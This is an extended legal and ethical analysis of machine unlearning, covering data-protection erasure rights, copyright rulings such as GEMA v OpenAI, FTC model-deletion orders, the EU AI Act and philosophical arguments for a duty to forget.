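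The strongest evidence against this view is that people have extracted training text from models. The HmbBfDI replies that an answer may match the training text by coincidence, and that the Court counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction requires expertise, and checking the result requires the training data. One research team spent only about $200 on queries, but the authority notes that this figure excludes the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

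On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand erasure from it. Training must still comply with the GDPR, and people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company that uses someone else's model is not acting unlawfully merely because the developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument about tokens is too broad, because it would also apply to a text file. A text file consists of fragments that mean nothing individually, but it can still contain a person's address because of how they are arranged. The fact that the whole training set cannot be recovered doesn't settle the matter either, since Susan's complaint is about one number, and she doesn't need nine terabytes of text to check whether the chatbot has it right. The HmbBfDI makes a stronger point when it warns that a plausible answer isn't proof of memorisation.

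In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected the general claim that models are always anonymous. It argued that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. These parameters may look nothing like the original text, but information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. A model's anonymity therefore depends on whether someone could extract the information.

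The EDPB therefore wants authorities to decide case by case. A model that its developer built to provide personal data about people in the training set, or to imitate a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificant for every data subject:

- the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model;
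- the likelihood that someone could obtain it, intentionally or not, by querying the model.

Authorities should consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. These depend on the cost, the time, the available technology and who has access to the model, so a model that anyone can download needs to withstand more attacks than a model that only a few employees use. The controller has to document its case, and the EDPB notes that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

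This test is very hard for a large language model to pass, because the model fails if someone can easily extract even one person's data. Text from much of the web includes a great many people unusual enough for a model to memorise. The test also depends on what someone can obtain from the model itself, whereas the mathematical definitions of unlearning compare the model with one retrained on less data.

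If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and there is nothing in it to erase. If it fails, Article 17 can apply to it, but the EDPB doesn't say which technical method would count as erasure. It mentions unlearning and output filters among the extra measures a developer could offer to strengthen its claim to a legitimate interest. It describes some of these measures as techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", without choosing between removal and suppression.

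Other German authorities have not all followed Hamburg. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July 2025 by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), suggests that whether a model's parameters are personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. This would mean that the same parameters could be personal data for one company and not for another. That fits the Court's emphasis on realistic means of identification, but Susan would have to find out which companies her rights apply to.

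The CNIL follows the EDPB's test and is more specific about how to apply it. It considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) adds that a company may be able to build a system around such a model so that use of the system falls outside the GDPR, although the model itself remains subject to it. To do this, the company must prevent users from reaching the model and must attack its own system to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant.

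| Authority | Can parameters be personal data? | What a person can have erased |
|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI | No | Data in the training text, and in a chatbot's inputs and outputs |
| EDPB | Yes, unless the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant | Also data in the model, if it isn't anonymous; no method prescribed |
| CNIL | Yes, and large language models generally contain some | Also data in the model, by retraining if proportionate and otherwise by filtering |

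The EDPB's view is more convincing than Hamburg's because it depends on what people can do with a model rather than on how the model stores information. It also carries more weight with regulators, who have to take account of the EDPB's opinions. Only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the GDPR, so neither authority can settle the question.

### How a request to erase data from a model would proceed

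The CNIL's guidance gives the most detailed account of what a developer should do. Applied to Susan's request, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer tells Susan whether it takes her request to concern the training text, the model or both.
2. It looks for her number in the training text, if it still has that text, and then prompts the model to see whether it has retained the number. It may ask Susan for the prompts that produced it.
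3. It weighs the sensitivity of the data, and the harm that disclosure could do, against the cost and difficulty of the remedy.
4. If retraining is proportionate, it deletes her data from the training text and retrains. It can handle many requests in one retraining run and use a filter until then.
5. If retraining is disproportionate, it filters the system's outputs, provided it can show that the filter is effective and that nobody can get around it.

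The CNIL gives two examples of the weighing in step 3. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse. In the second, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

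The guidance has become more accommodating to developers. An earlier version, the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), told them to consider retraining whenever it wasn't disproportionate. The 2026 version offers output filters as the alternative, which the earlier one didn't, and the CNIL says it wants to protect people's rights without preventing innovation. It also warns developers that if unlearning techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

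The CNIL prefers a general filter, which detects and disguises personal data of any kind, to a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist is a sensitive document, and blocking certain names may reveal who is on it. A general filter avoids this but will also block harmless information, such as the phone number of a restaurant owner who wants customers to call.

The hardest requirement to meet is that nobody can circumvent the filter. Tests cannot prove this, so a literal reading would rule out nearly all filters. The CNIL presumably expects regulators to ask whether a filter withstands realistic attacks, as the EDPB does when it refers to means people are reasonably likely to use.

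### Does the search engine precedent help?

The idea that hiding information can satisfy a right to be forgotten comes from two rulings on search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González objected to search results that linked to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld his complaint against Google.

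The Court of Justice agreed that Google was a controller in its own right. It held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the original page is lawful and stays online. As a rule, the person's rights override both the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that name. This may not hold if, for example, the person plays a role in public life.

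People could still find the page by searching for other words. The Court based the ruling on the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but courts and regulators have since applied the approach under Article 17.

The CNIL had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from every version of its search engine. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from the versions for all member states and, where necessary, take measures that prevented or at least seriously discouraged people in the EU from reaching them by searching for the person's name. National authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

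These rulings help a developer that wants to filter its chatbot's answers, because they show that European law can accept a remedy that leaves the information in the company's systems, even if a determined user can get around it. *Google Spain* also tied a search engine's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which supports the CNIL's attention to what is feasible.

But language models differ from search engines in ways that weaken the analogy:

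- **The source.** Google pointed to a page that somebody else had published and might have had a right to keep online. A developer chose to copy the text and train on it, so its own use of the data is at issue.
- **The target.** A search engine can block a particular link for a particular name. A chatbot can give the same information in countless wordings, in another language or in answer to a question that never mentions the name.
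- **Control.** Google runs its search engine on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the developer's filter.
- **The public interest.** The Court was protecting access to lawful publications. This matters when a chatbot reports a politician's conviction, but much less when it recites a private phone number.

The analogy is therefore reasonable when someone objects to what a chatbot tells other people and the developer runs the chatbot itself, but it is poor for a model that anyone can download. It also doesn't help someone who complains that the developer had no right to use the data at all, because the Court decided what a search engine must stop showing, not whether a company may keep a product built from unlawfully obtained data.

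### What happened to complaints about false statements

Some of the best-known complaints about ChatGPT concern false statements it generated about people. Erasure is a poor fit for these complaints because the training data may contain no false document to remove. A model can produce a false statement by combining true details about someone with patterns from other people's stories, and retraining it without any pages about that person may just lead it to generate more unsupported claims about them.

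Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The service resumed about a month later, after OpenAI agreed to changes, including a way for people to have inaccurate information about them erased. OpenAI told the Garante that correcting such information was not yet technically possible.

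In April 2024 noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* identifies the figure as Schrems. She reports that OpenAI neither corrected the error nor answered his request to know what data it was processing. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date only by blocking everything about him.

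A complaint to the Norwegian authority in March 2025 concerned a much more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. By the time noyb complained on his behalf, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete it and adjust the model.

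Neither of noyb's complaints appears to have led to a published decision on whether OpenAI must change its model. The main results so far are practical measures such as request forms, blocked answers and web searches that make some errors less likely. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force reported in May 2024 that a company cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a breach of the GDPR. This is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's view that cost and difficulty can justify refusing a request. Both could hold if a company may choose a less expensive remedy or refuse a weak claim, but may not leave a serious harm unremedied.

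Even Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, would give Holmen some protection. It concludes that a person who receives false information about themselves from a chatbot can demand access, rectification and, where the conditions apply, erasure for the input and output. But correcting one answer is of little use if the chatbot generates the same falsehood for the next user. To be effective, the right has to cover future answers, which in practice means a filter or a change to the model.

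### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of the rules. The proposal isn't law yet. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text.

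A new Article 88bis would state that developers may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, though they would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The proposal makes an exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

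This resembles the CNIL's order of preference, with removal first and suppression as the fallback. By Cornelißen's account, however, the Council would allow suppression only where deletion is technically impossible, while the CNIL already allows it where retraining is disproportionate. Retraining is expensive but nearly always possible for a developer that still has its data, so the availability of suppression would depend heavily on whether courts treat unaffordable retraining as impossible. The fallback also covers only sensitive data, so Susan's phone number would remain subject to the ordinary rules on objection and erasure.

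The Council would keep the right to object for all uses of personal data in AI. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the proposal a "digital expropriation" and dismisses this safeguard because the right to object would apply anyway. That is true for any developer that relies on a legitimate interest, as most would. The larger effect on erasure may be indirect. If the law declares that training normally has a legal basis, people will find it harder to argue that a developer processed their data unlawfully and will depend more on the right to object.

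The proposal won't settle whether parameters contain personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on anonymisation, which could make its test for models more precise.

### California's deletion rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have businesses delete their personal information. It covers for-profit companies above a certain size and those that trade heavily in personal data. A business must act on a request within 45 days and can extend this once by another 45 if it tells the person. Under the state's regulations, it can comply by permanently erasing the information, altering it so that it no longer identifies the person, or merging it into group statistics. It can leave archives and backups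 alone until it next restores or uses them.

In 2024 California's legislature passed AB 1008 to clarify what forms personal information can take. Since January 2025 the law's list of those forms has included "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", alongside compressed and encrypted files. A company in California therefore can't rely on Hamburg's argument that a model contains only abstract numbers.

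But the amendment doesn't explain how to delete information from a model, and its wording is open to dispute. A developer might argue that a chatbot with a good filter is no longer "capable of outputting" Susan's number. Susan could answer that the underlying model can still output it, and that someone might get past the filter.

For language models, the limits on this right matter more than the definition. The right covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request, and the law excludes most information lawfully available to the public. If Susan typed her number into a chatbot and the company trained on her conversation, she has a strong claim. If the company copied the number from a public website, she probably has none, although in Europe she could object and demand erasure.

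A separate law, the Delete Act of 2023, closes part of this gap for data brokers, which sell information about people who have never dealt with them. Residents can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the site for requests at least every 45 days and delete the data. This may keep some personal information out of future training sets, but the law doesn't oblige a developer that bought the data earlier to remove it from a finished model, unless the developer is itself a data broker.

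## What do copyright law, regulators' remedies and the EU AI Act require?

Copyright law can require a developer to destroy copied works, stop holding them in a model, or stop its chatbot from reproducing them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete whole models built with wrongly obtained data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to control certain risks, and unlearning might help them comply, though the Act doesn't mention it by name. None of these rules requires a model to match the retrained reference.

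### Three ways to infringe copyright

A developer that trains a model on song lyrics copies them into its training corpus. The model's parameters may then store the lyrics in recoverable form, and the chatbot may output them or something very similar. All three can infringe copyright, and each needs a different remedy.

| Possible wrong | What would answer it | Would unlearning help? |
|---|---|---|
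| Copying works into the training corpus | Deleting the files, and paying for the copying | No, because the copying has already happened |
| Holding a copy in the parameters | A model from which nobody can recover the work | Yes, if it removes the work; a filter leaves the copy in place |
| Producing outputs that are too similar | Preventing those outputs | Suppression may be enough, if it works |

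GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued Suno, an American company whose software generates songs on request. In July 2026, Munich Regional Court I forbade Suno to copy six songs for training in the United States, to store them as parameters on servers in Germany, or to produce altered versions of them (LG München I, 2026). The court banned the copying even though Suno argued that its training was fair use under American law.

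Suno also cited its safeguards, including a filter for copyrighted lyrics and a procedure for reporting outputs. GEMA replied that these might stop the model from outputting a song but did not remove the copy inside it. The court banned storage separately from outputs, so a filter could satisfy only part of the order.

### Do the parameters contain a copy?

The same court had already ruled on language models in *GEMA v OpenAI*. The judgment of 11 November 2025, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on them. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and received recognisable lyrics.

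OpenAI argued that its models store no texts. It said that the parameters reflect patterns from the whole training set, that no identifiable set of them embodies one song, and that a particular sequence of words becomes probable only when the model processes a prompt. Hamburg's data protection authority uses much the same argument to deny that parameters are personal data.

The court disagreed. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and the questions too simple to have supplied the words, so the models must have memorised them. EU law defines reproduction very broadly, and German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive it, with or without a device. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though compression discards some of the sound. The court also compared the parameters to a type of JPEG file that spreads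 a picture's information throughout the file, so GEMA didn't have to show which parameters held which song.

OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies developers make while assembling a training corpus. It doesn't cover copies that remain in the model, because they serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't allow them to train on protected works at all.

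OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody could yet make a model unlearn particular content. The court still refused to give it six months to comply, because GEMA had sent its warning letter more than a year earlier and OpenAI itself had said that training a new model takes six months. OpenAI could also buy a licence. The court was much less accommodating than the French data protection authority, which would ask whether retraining was proportionate. The court left open whether hardship could ever limit such an injunction, and found no exceptional hardship in this case.

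A developer could comply with this ruling without matching the retrained reference. The court distinguished memorised lyrics from general information, such as grammar and word choice, which a model may learn from a song. A model could therefore keep what it learned about rhyme, provided nobody could recover the words. Removing one document might not be enough, because popular lyrics appear on many websites. Training the model to refuse wouldn't be enough either, since the court held that a copy exists even if someone needs full access to the parameters to reveal it. But a rightsholder who can't get the lyrics with simple prompts will find it hard to prove that a copy remains.

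OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the ban on copies in the models if it provides €200,000 as security. The Court of Justice of the EU may have to decide what counts as a copy. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, notes that a related case, C-250/25, was already pending there.

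German scholars are divided on the judgment. Förster (2026) reports that Hofmann finds its core convincing, while Peukert objects that parameters don't represent any particular work. Peukert's objection is true of any single parameter, but it is less persuasive when the model outputs most of a song in response to a one-line question. It is stronger for Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", where the model got four lines right and made up the rest.

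### Why a London court reached the opposite result

The English High Court had ruled on *Getty Images v Stability AI* a week earlier, on 4 November 2025 (Norton Rose Fulbright, *A landmark decision in Munich*). Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial. It had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed outputs. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. Getty argued that the downloadable model was such a copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

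Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, so a file of parameters could in principle qualify. But she held that something can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. Training had changed Stable Diffusion's parameters without storing any of Getty's pictures in them. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had outputs that matched the song lyrics and inferred that the models had memorised them. Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the London court never had to decide what would follow if someone could extract one. Neither court thought that a model's technical form alone determines whether it contains a copy. Both approaches suggest that if a model hasn't memorised a work, its parameters contain no copy for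 the developer to remove, but they might still differ about a model that has memorised one.

In Munich, Suno argued that its model's parameters were far too small to hold even 1% of its training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six particular songs.

### What Anthropic had to destroy

American courts can reach a different result because of fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued the company behind the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the trained models had retained compressed copies of their books, but still held that training on the books was fair use. The company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and he ruled that keeping them in a permanent library was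 not fair use.

The parties then settled for at least $1.5 billion. According to law students Kawrani and Joshi, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had taken from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror within 30 days of a final judgment. The settlement didn't require the company to delete, retrain or alter any model. It also left the authors free to sue over outputs.

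Kawrani and Joshi object that Anthropic can comply with the settlement without undoing what it did, because deleting the files leaves the books' influence in the models. They are right about the models, but the judge had objected to how Anthropic acquired and kept the books, and destroying the pirated files addresses that. The criticism would be stronger if he had found the training itself unlawful. The requirement to "delete the books" applies only to the files, so the models may still retain content from the books.

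### Why a program can't measure "substantial similarity"

To prevent infringing outputs, a developer would like a program that decides whether an output is too close to a copyrighted work. US courts ask whether the two are "substantially similar". Bogen and colleagues argue that no measure of similarity is enough to decide this for every work.

The main difficulty is that copyright protects an author's expression, not ideas or facts. A colour scheme may contribute to one picture's originality but not to another's. A program can count matching pixels or words, but someone has to judge which of the matches are protected. This is especially awkward for Mickey Mouse, because his earliest films entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, while some later versions of him are still protected. Whether a match is protected may therefore depend on which details a picture borrows.

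The Munich lyrics show the same problem with text. When asked about the song "36 Grad", the chatbot gave the 25-word refrain correctly and then invented a verse. If the invented verse had 75 words, only a quarter of the answer would match the song, and the answer might count as harmless under a score based on overlap. The court examined the refrain's rhymes, its rhythm and its reversal of a common saying before deciding that it was original enough to be protected. A match of the same length with a weather report might not infringe copyright.

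The intended use also matters. Someone who asks for a picture of Spider-Man may want to parody him, which can be fair use, or to sell T-shirts. The output could be identical in both cases, and the system usually has no information about what the user plans to do with it.

Removing the original works from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs won't infringe copyright. The image generator CommonCanvas can produce pictures of Mickey Mouse even though he appears in its training data only in people's own photographs, and Bogen and colleagues point out that a court might find these pictures substantially similar to Disney's. Removing enough data to prevent this could also mean removing other cartoon mice, which Disney doesn't own.

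Bogen and colleagues reject the use of a retrained model as evidence of independent creation, which is a defence to copyright infringement. The developer would retrain without the plaintiff's work and show that the new model produces the same picture. But the remaining data may include other copies of the work, or pictures based on it, as it did with CommonCanvas. A different picture would also be inconclusive, because two models can produce different pictures even if they trained on the same data.

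Courts will therefore have to judge suppression by how well it works in tests, and accept that it will block some lawful outputs and miss some unlawful ones. Suppression is probably good enough to stop a chatbot from reciting popular lyrics, since a filter can search for the exact words. It is much less reliable for a character that a model can draw in many different poses.

### Deleting the whole model

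A regulator can avoid these problems by ordering a company to delete an entire model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the principle that wrongdoers should give up what they gained. Bogen and colleagues note that people often call it model destruction in copyright cases.

In 2019, the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, required Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Its 2021 order against Everalbum made this remedy better known. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about when face recognition was on and had broken its promise to delete the photos of customers who closed their accounts.

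Everalbum had to delete:

- the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts;
- the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent;
- any models or algorithms it had developed, even in part, with biometric data from the app's users.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". If it had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the technology it built with them.

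In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had collected personal information from children without proper parental consent. WW had to pay $1.5 million, delete the information, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

The FTC has since used the remedy in several other cases. In 2023 it required the doorbell camera company Ring to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had viewed unlawfully. The same year, it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from the face images it had used to look for suspected shoplifters. In 2024 it required the software company Avast to delete algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from customers' browsing data.

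Disgorgement requires the company to delete the whole model, so it needs no unlearning method to separate the tainted data's influence from everything else. The company only has to know that the data helped to build the model, without specifying a forget set any further or retraining a reference model for comparison. An inspector only has to check that the company has deleted the model file and every copy of it. The company may retrain from scratch on data it obtained lawfully.

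A company that has to delete a model also loses everything the model learned from lawful data. That loss was easier to justify for Everalbum, which built its face recognition with its own customers' photos, than it would be for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, only a tiny fraction of them unlawful. Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, never answered the FTC's complaint, and the other companies agreed to their orders, so it is unclear whether a court would impose deletion on a developer that fought it. Deleting a model also doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

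European data protection authorities may have a similar power. Kawrani and Joshi quote the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models, which says that authorities might order the erasure of a whole dataset or of "the AI model itself". They argue that destruction is a poor remedy for machine learning because data leaves traces in the parameters. This is a good objection to deleting only the dataset, but deleting the model removes the traces too. A better objection to deleting a large model is that it may be disproportionate.

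The threat of disgorgement could also make unlearning more attractive, because a company would rather remove the unlawful data's influence than lose a model worth billions. But a regulator has little reason to accept unlearning instead unless the company can prove that it worked, which the company can't do with the usual methods for language models.

### Where the EU AI Act could call for unlearning

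The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets different duties for different kinds of AI. Its strictest general rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, including large language models, and are stricter for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

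The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are a more immediate concern for developers of language models than its duties for high-risk systems. The general-purpose duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

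*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six ways unlearning could help a company meet its duties. It counts a method as unlearning only if it changes the model's parameters, which excludes output filters.

| Possible use | Whose duty it could help with | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Improving accuracy by removing mislabelled or outdated data | High-risk systems | Finding the data that causes the errors |
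| Reducing bias | High-risk systems and systemic-risk models | Unlearning can't supply data that was missing |
| Preventing attacks that extract confidential training data | High-risk systems and systemic-risk models | Removing some records can expose others |
| Undoing data poisoning | High-risk systems and systemic-risk models | Finding the planted examples, and removing their effect without harming the model |
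| Preventing other harmful outputs | High-risk systems and systemic-risk models | Defining a forget set for a concept or skill |
| Complying with copyright law | All general-purpose models | Measuring whether outputs are too similar |

These duties mostly concern what a system does, so each needs its own test. If a company removes mislabelled scans to make a medical system more accurate, Marino and colleagues would judge the result by the system's accuracy. The company does not need to prove that the scans no longer influence the system. Finding only some of the bad scans may be enough, although other research suggests that removing only part of the corrupted data can backfire. After a poisoning attack, the natural test is whether the attacker's trigger still works.

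A model could match the retrained reference and still fail these tests. Suppose a recruitment system rates women poorly because its training data contained few successful women. Removing biased examples won't add the missing ones, and a perfectly retrained model might be just as unfair. Unlearning confidential data may come too late or draw attention to what the company removed. Marino and colleagues think that training with differential privacy is safer where it is practical. A company that uses someone else's finished model can't change how it was trained, so unlearning may still be useful there.

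The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' choice to opt out of text and data mining. If a developer ignores an opt-out and trains on the work, Marino and colleagues assume that unlearning can't cure the violation, because it happened when the developer used the work. Unlearning could still reduce the risk of further infringement through outputs. They want EU lawmakers to confirm whether their assumption is right. They also warn that developers will have to verify opt-outs, because people could make false requests to damage a model.

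The *GEMA v OpenAI* judgment gives developers another reason to consider removing memorised lyrics from a model. If lyrics memorised in the parameters are a copy, the infringement continues for as long as the developer keeps the model. Unlearning couldn't undo the original training, but it might end the infringement. Marino and colleagues wrote before the judgment and considered only the training data and the outputs.

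Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality standards for the datasets behind high-risk systems. Marino and colleagues believe that a company has to meet these standards in the dataset itself. If so, unlearning can't make up for a dataset that falls short of them. It is unclear whether a company that corrects its dataset must also remove the old data's influence from models it has already trained. If it must, unlearning could be cheaper than retraining.

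Marino and colleagues ask lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply with the Act, but lawmakers would do better to answer the open legal questions first. They report that current methods mostly fail against data poisoning and aren't good enough for copyright, so a general endorsement could let companies claim compliance by using a method that doesn't work. The Act already allows companies to use unlearning where it reduces a risk, and they can combine it with filters or better data.

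## What can justify unlearning morally, and how much of it is owed?

People have different moral reasons for wanting a model to forget something, and what a developer owes them depends on the reason. If Susan is afraid that a stalker will get her phone number from a chatbot, a filter that never failed would be enough. If she objects that a company trained a model on her medical records without asking, a filter wouldn't resolve her objection, because the company would still have a product built from her records. Retraining the model without them would resolve it, but may cost so much that the company can reasonably offer something less.

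### Five reasons to demand forgetting

| Reason | Who can make the demand | What would meet it | Would a filter that never failed be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from disclosure | The person whom disclosure would hurt | Nobody can get the information from the model | Yes |
| No consent to the model's holding the information | The person or community it came from | The data no longer influences the model | No |
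| Freedom to outgrow one's past | The person whose past it is | The model neither reports the old facts nor uses them to judge the person | Only if it also blocks that use |
| Ownership of creative work | The person who made or owns it | Permission, credit or payment, or removal of what the work contributed | It would stop copying, but not unpaid use |
| Public safety | Nobody in particular | People can't use the model to do serious harm | Yes, if nobody can switch it off |

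When the reason for unlearning is harm, a developer owes more protection the worse the harm would be. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, the philosopher Basu (2022) quotes an anonymous person who became afraid to go to the mall with their family after a former boyfriend put naked pictures of them on a website. A filter that fails once in ten thousand attempts might be acceptable for protecting information about someone's taste in music, but not for material like this.

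Lack of consent can be a good reason for unlearning even if no one's personal information is ever exposed. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, describe a fictionalised case in which an Indigenous person discovers that a developer used their de-identified health data to train a model that predicts diabetes complications. They had not given continuing, culturally informed consent, and they want to withdraw. A community could make the same demand if it approved the use of its members' data under a research agreement and later changed its mind. Porter and colleagues think that approximate methods may be inadequate for requests based on consent, and that the developer may have to use a certified method, retrain the model or retire it.

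Demands based on public safety are unusual because they have no individual claimant. Someone who wants a chatbot to lose its knowledge of nerve agents is usually not trying to get anyone's data back. Anyone could be a victim, so nobody can waive the demand or accept money to drop it. The forget set is often impossible to define too, since the dangerous knowledge may come from thousands of ordinary chemistry texts.

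Ken Ziyu Liu's *Machine Unlearning in 2024* distinguishes "access revocation", in which people take back their data, from "model correction", which fixes something undesirable in the model. Liu thinks model correction can be useful without formal guarantees, because people already deploy models that seem safe enough. It is reasonable to forgo a guarantee that particular data no longer influences the model, since a model retrained without that data might be just as dangerous. But that doesn't justify accepting weak evidence of safety, because a leaked recipe for a toxin could hurt far more people than a leaked phone number.

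### Why forgetting can be a duty

Basu's work gives the fullest philosophical support for the freedom to outgrow one's past. She starts from the philosopher Lindemann's idea that our identities consist partly of the stories that we and other people tell about us. Her argument has four main steps:

1. Each of us has a fundamental interest in shaping our identity and how we present ourselves to others.
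2. Other people's thoughts can damage this interest even if they never voice them. If your mother believes that you have wasted your degree, you can object to the belief itself, and not only to her mentioning it at a dinner party.
3. People change, and a story that was once accurate may no longer fit.
4. Someone who keeps holding an old story against a person can therefore wrong them, and sometimes has a duty to let it go.

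One of her examples is juvenile arrest records. American juvenile courts used to destroy them so that adults would not be stigmatized for childhood mistakes, and in 1965 Arizona's supreme court wrote of burying such errors "in the graveyard of the forgotten past". Lawmakers weakened these protections in the 1980s and 1990s. The police may now share a record with the child's school and with social services, which each have their own rules for keeping it. Erasing one copy does little for someone whose school has already expelled them, and a model trained on the records would be another copy.

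Basu calls this a prima facie duty, meaning that other considerations can defeat it, such as the public's interest in misconduct that a whistleblower has revealed. People also cannot demand that others forget them entirely. In Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend*, Lila wants to vanish without leaving a trace, and Basu thinks Lila asks too much of the friend who remembers her. By this standard, a woman arrested for shoplifting at 15 has a good claim at 40 to have the arrest forgotten, but a minister convicted of bribery last year has no such claim.

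The duty doesn't always require destroying the memory. Basu calls complete erasure "no-trace forgetting" and distinguishes it from two weaker kinds. In archival forgetting, the information still exists but is hard to find, like an old newspaper in a library. She points out that if the notices about Mario Costeja González's debts had existed only in print, people would in effect have forgotten them eventually. In siloing, someone keeps a memory apart from the rest of their thinking. For example, a doctor who meets a patient in a shop should set aside what she knows about his rash and not mention it.

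To silo a fact from a task, a model must not let it affect the result, even if the model never mentions it. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down the 40-year-old because of her arrest. A filter that stops the model from mentioning the arrest would hide the reason for her low score without changing the score.

### Three modes of forgetting

Aslam and colleagues set out three modes, from strongest to weakest, and connect each to an idea from the philosophy of knowledge. They say that a model "knows" information if it has encoded it in a form it can reproduce or act on. This doesn't require the model to have beliefs or a mind.

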